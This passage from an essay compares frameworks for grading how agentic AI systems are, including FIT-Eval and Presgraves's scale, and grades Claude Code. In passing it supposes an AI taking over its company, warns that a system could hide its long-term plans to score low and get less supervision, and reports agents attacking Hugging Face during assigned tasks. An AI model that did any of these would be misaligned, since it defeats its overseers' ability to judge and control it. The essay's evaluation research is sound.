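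The lower levels of goal formation are closer to Ngo's list. At level 2, a system breaks an assigned goal into steps using a fixed template, and at level 3 it adapts those steps as needed. Together, these cover much of planning and flexibility. Level 4 requires a system to pursue long-term objectives of its own, and level 5 requires it to override assigned tasks that conflict with its purpose. These levels grade where a goal comes from, so the parcel company's AI could take over the company to meet its owners' goal and still reach only level 3.

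### Inferring intent from conduct

Courts can't observe a defendant's intentions, so they infer them from what the defendant did. Chiappetta and Mahari apply the same idea to AI systems. They worry that an agent may cause harm through a chain of actions that no human intended, in which case the law may struggle to hold anyone liable. Their Functional Intentionality Test draws on American case law and the philosophy of intention, and scores five dimensions from 0 to 4:

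- Purpose: the system keeps a stable goal, even when someone tries to redirect it.
- Foresight: it predicts the consequences of its actions and uses the predictions to decide.
- Volition: it starts subtasks that nobody asked for.
- Temporal commitment: it sticks to its goals and plans through long or interrupted tasks.
- Coherence: its decisions, explanations and actions fit together.

They also propose a scoring procedure called FIT-Eval, which uses artificial planning problems, longer tasks that require tools, and stress tests in which the evaluator interrupts or distracts the system. A system scores 2 for foresight if it identifies the direct results of its actions, 3 if it anticipates delayed or indirect ones, and 4 if it reliably forecasts several branching futures.

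The overall score is the average of the five dimension scores, and determines how much supervision the system needs. A score of at least 3.0 puts it at level 3, and a score of at least 3.6 puts it at level 4, the highest. Chiappetta and Mahari's only worked example is an imaginary AI that drafts contracts, which they score at about 3.0. They suggest that at level 3, a lawyer might have to approve the key clauses of its contracts. But if a rater took one point off any dimension, the average would fall to about 2.8 and the AI would drop to level 2.

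Foresight covers part of what Ngo meant by consequentialism and scale. Purpose is close to Adam Shimi's version of coherence, which is keeping the same goal for long enough. The test's own coherence dimension would detect the inconsistency when the hotel AI plans to hold forty rooms and then sells them, provided the AI reveals its plan.

An auditor can run FIT-Eval without access to a model's internals, so it would work on commercial products. Chiappetta and Mahari warn that a system might feign intentional behaviour during the evaluation. More worryingly, Ngo's argument suggests that a system that understood the test could hide its long-term plans, get a low score and receive less supervision.

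### Measures for each dimension

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) collects existing tests and sorts them under five dimensions from Bent's earlier work: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence (staying consistent across memory, context and intent). It reproduces the levels from FIT-Eval and from the agentic profiles, along with dozens of formulas. Because it is a catalogue, its reliability depends on which test a researcher picks.

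Two of the formulas bear on flexibility. An agent's loop rate is

1 − u/T,

where T is the number of actions it took and u is the number of different ones. The wasp that dragged back her cricket and checked her burrow forty times took 80 actions of two kinds, for a loop rate of 0.975. That makes it a fair measure of sphexishness, though a robot that correctly tightened forty bolts could get much the same score. Researchers can avoid this by counting different states instead of different actions, since each tightened bolt changes the state.

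Plan adherence is the share of steps at which an agent's action matches the same step of a reference plan. If an agent makes one sensible extra check before perfectly following a plan of ten different steps, every action comes one step late and its plan adherence is zero. The measure also rewards inflexibility when the plan needs to change. The ferry that kept its heading after the current stopped would get a perfect score, even though it hit the bank.

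Feng and colleagues argue, also in the compendium, that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. They grade autonomy by the user's role, from an operator who directs the agent to an observer who can only watch. A company could move an agent most of the way along this scale by removing the steps at which the agent asks for approval.

### Whether other raters would agree

None of these scales has strong evidence that two people would give the same system the same score. Chiappetta and Mahari leave testing agreement between raters to future work. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel assigned their levels themselves and briefly justified each one.

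Presgraves was more systematic. For each score, he quoted the threshold the system had met and recorded why it didn't reach the next one. But he was the only rater, and he says the scale is not a validated instrument. He developed it alongside the systems he first meant to score, which may partly explain high scores.

Agreement between raters would also be hard to interpret with so few systems. In the scores for active use, Presgraves gave one system a 3 for self-awareness and the other five a 2. If a second rater also gave one 3 and five 2s, but gave the 3 to a different system, the two raters would agree on four of the six systems, or 67%. That is less than the 72% they would average by assigning the same scores at random. A useful study would need more systems with more varied scores.

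*Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Wissuchek and Zschech, 2025) presents a typology with eight dimensions and levels that run from non-agentic to a speculative "general intelligence". To try it on more systems, Wissuchek and Zschech had OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI that searches for sources and writes reports, find 43 systems, classify them and explain its choices. They also asked it for feedback on the typology. This test shows that the categories can accommodate many systems, but it doesn't replace having human raters classify the same systems independently.

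### Grading Claude Code

Claude Code is an agent from Anthropic that edits files and runs commands in a programmer's project. Presgraves graded it running Sonnet 4.6, using evidence from May 2026. Its agentic profile would probably match the one Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools: 3 for autonomy, 3 for efficacy, 4 for goal complexity and 3 for generality. The table sets the closest items on both scales beside a rough grade on each of Ngo's criteria.

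| Ngo's criterion | Rough grade | Autonomous Agency Scale, in use | Agentic profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Moderate | Self-awareness: 2 | No equivalent |
| Planning | High | Goal formation: 3 | Goal complexity: 4 |
| Consequentialism | Unclear | No equivalent | No equivalent |
| Scale | Unknown | No equivalent | No equivalent |
| Coherence | Fairly high | No equivalent | No equivalent |
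| Flexibility | Moderate | Goal formation: 3 | Goal complexity: 4 |

The rough grades rest partly on studies of related models. Sonnet 4.6 was among the most planful models in the factor analysis of agents' traits. Sonnet 4.5 kept to its goal under pressure, which suggests fairly high coherence. Flexibility is weaker, since even Claude Opus 4.8 usually missed its own mistakes when it continued a failed run. Claude Code must connect its actions with their effects to fix its errors, but it might do this out of something like habit. There is little evidence about whether effects a year away would change its choices.

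Claude Code looks much less agentic on Presgraves's averages than on the other two lists, scoring 2.29 out of 5 in use and 0.57 when idle. This is partly because he includes abilities a coding agent hardly needs, such as social agency, for which it scores 1. More importantly, its idle score is low because it does only scheduled work between tasks. Ngo's criteria require an agent to keep a goal for more than a few minutes, not to be active all the time. If Claude Code chooses plans by their outcomes, it would meet most of Ngo's criteria during a long task and could reasonably count as an agent for that time.

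The difference matters for safety because an agent with a low idle score can still do harm during an assigned task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so while working on tasks that OpenAI had given them.

The agentic profile depends more on the setting. Claude Code has less autonomy if a programmer has to approve every command than if it runs unattended overnight, though the model is the same. Its efficacy is hard to grade. It can delete a file without a human intermediary, so its environment isn't really "mediated", but it doesn't move physical objects either.

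### Which criteria recur

Planning is the most common of Ngo's criteria in these lists, nearly all of which include it in some form. Flexibility usually appears as adaptation or as part of pursuing a complex goal. FIT-Eval and the compendium include coherence, though mostly as consistency that an observer can check.

These similarities don't seem to come from Ngo. Neither Presgraves nor Chiappetta and Mahari cite him, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cite only one of his papers, a co-written one on side effects. Chan and his co-authors trace their ideas to Dennett, to textbooks on AI and to economists' work on people who delegate tasks to others. Wissuchek and Zschech start from Barandiaran's definition of minimal agency and an account of artificial agents by Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders.

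Self-awareness is almost absent from the later scales except the Autonomous Agency Scale, which uses the term in a different sense. They mostly replace consequentialism with acting as if one had a goal, or with predicting consequences. Ngo's criterion of scale includes distance in space, but the later scales leave this out and mainly measure the length of a task or forecast.

Later scales instead grade AI agents on autonomy from humans, reach and generality. Reach, or efficacy, measures what a system can affect, whereas Ngo's scale criterion concerns what it cares about. A program that controls a dam can flood a town 50 kilometres away without representing the town. Its operators need to know about that danger, which an efficacy rating would show. Ngo's scale criterion would matter if the program chose when to open the gates based on what would happen to the town.
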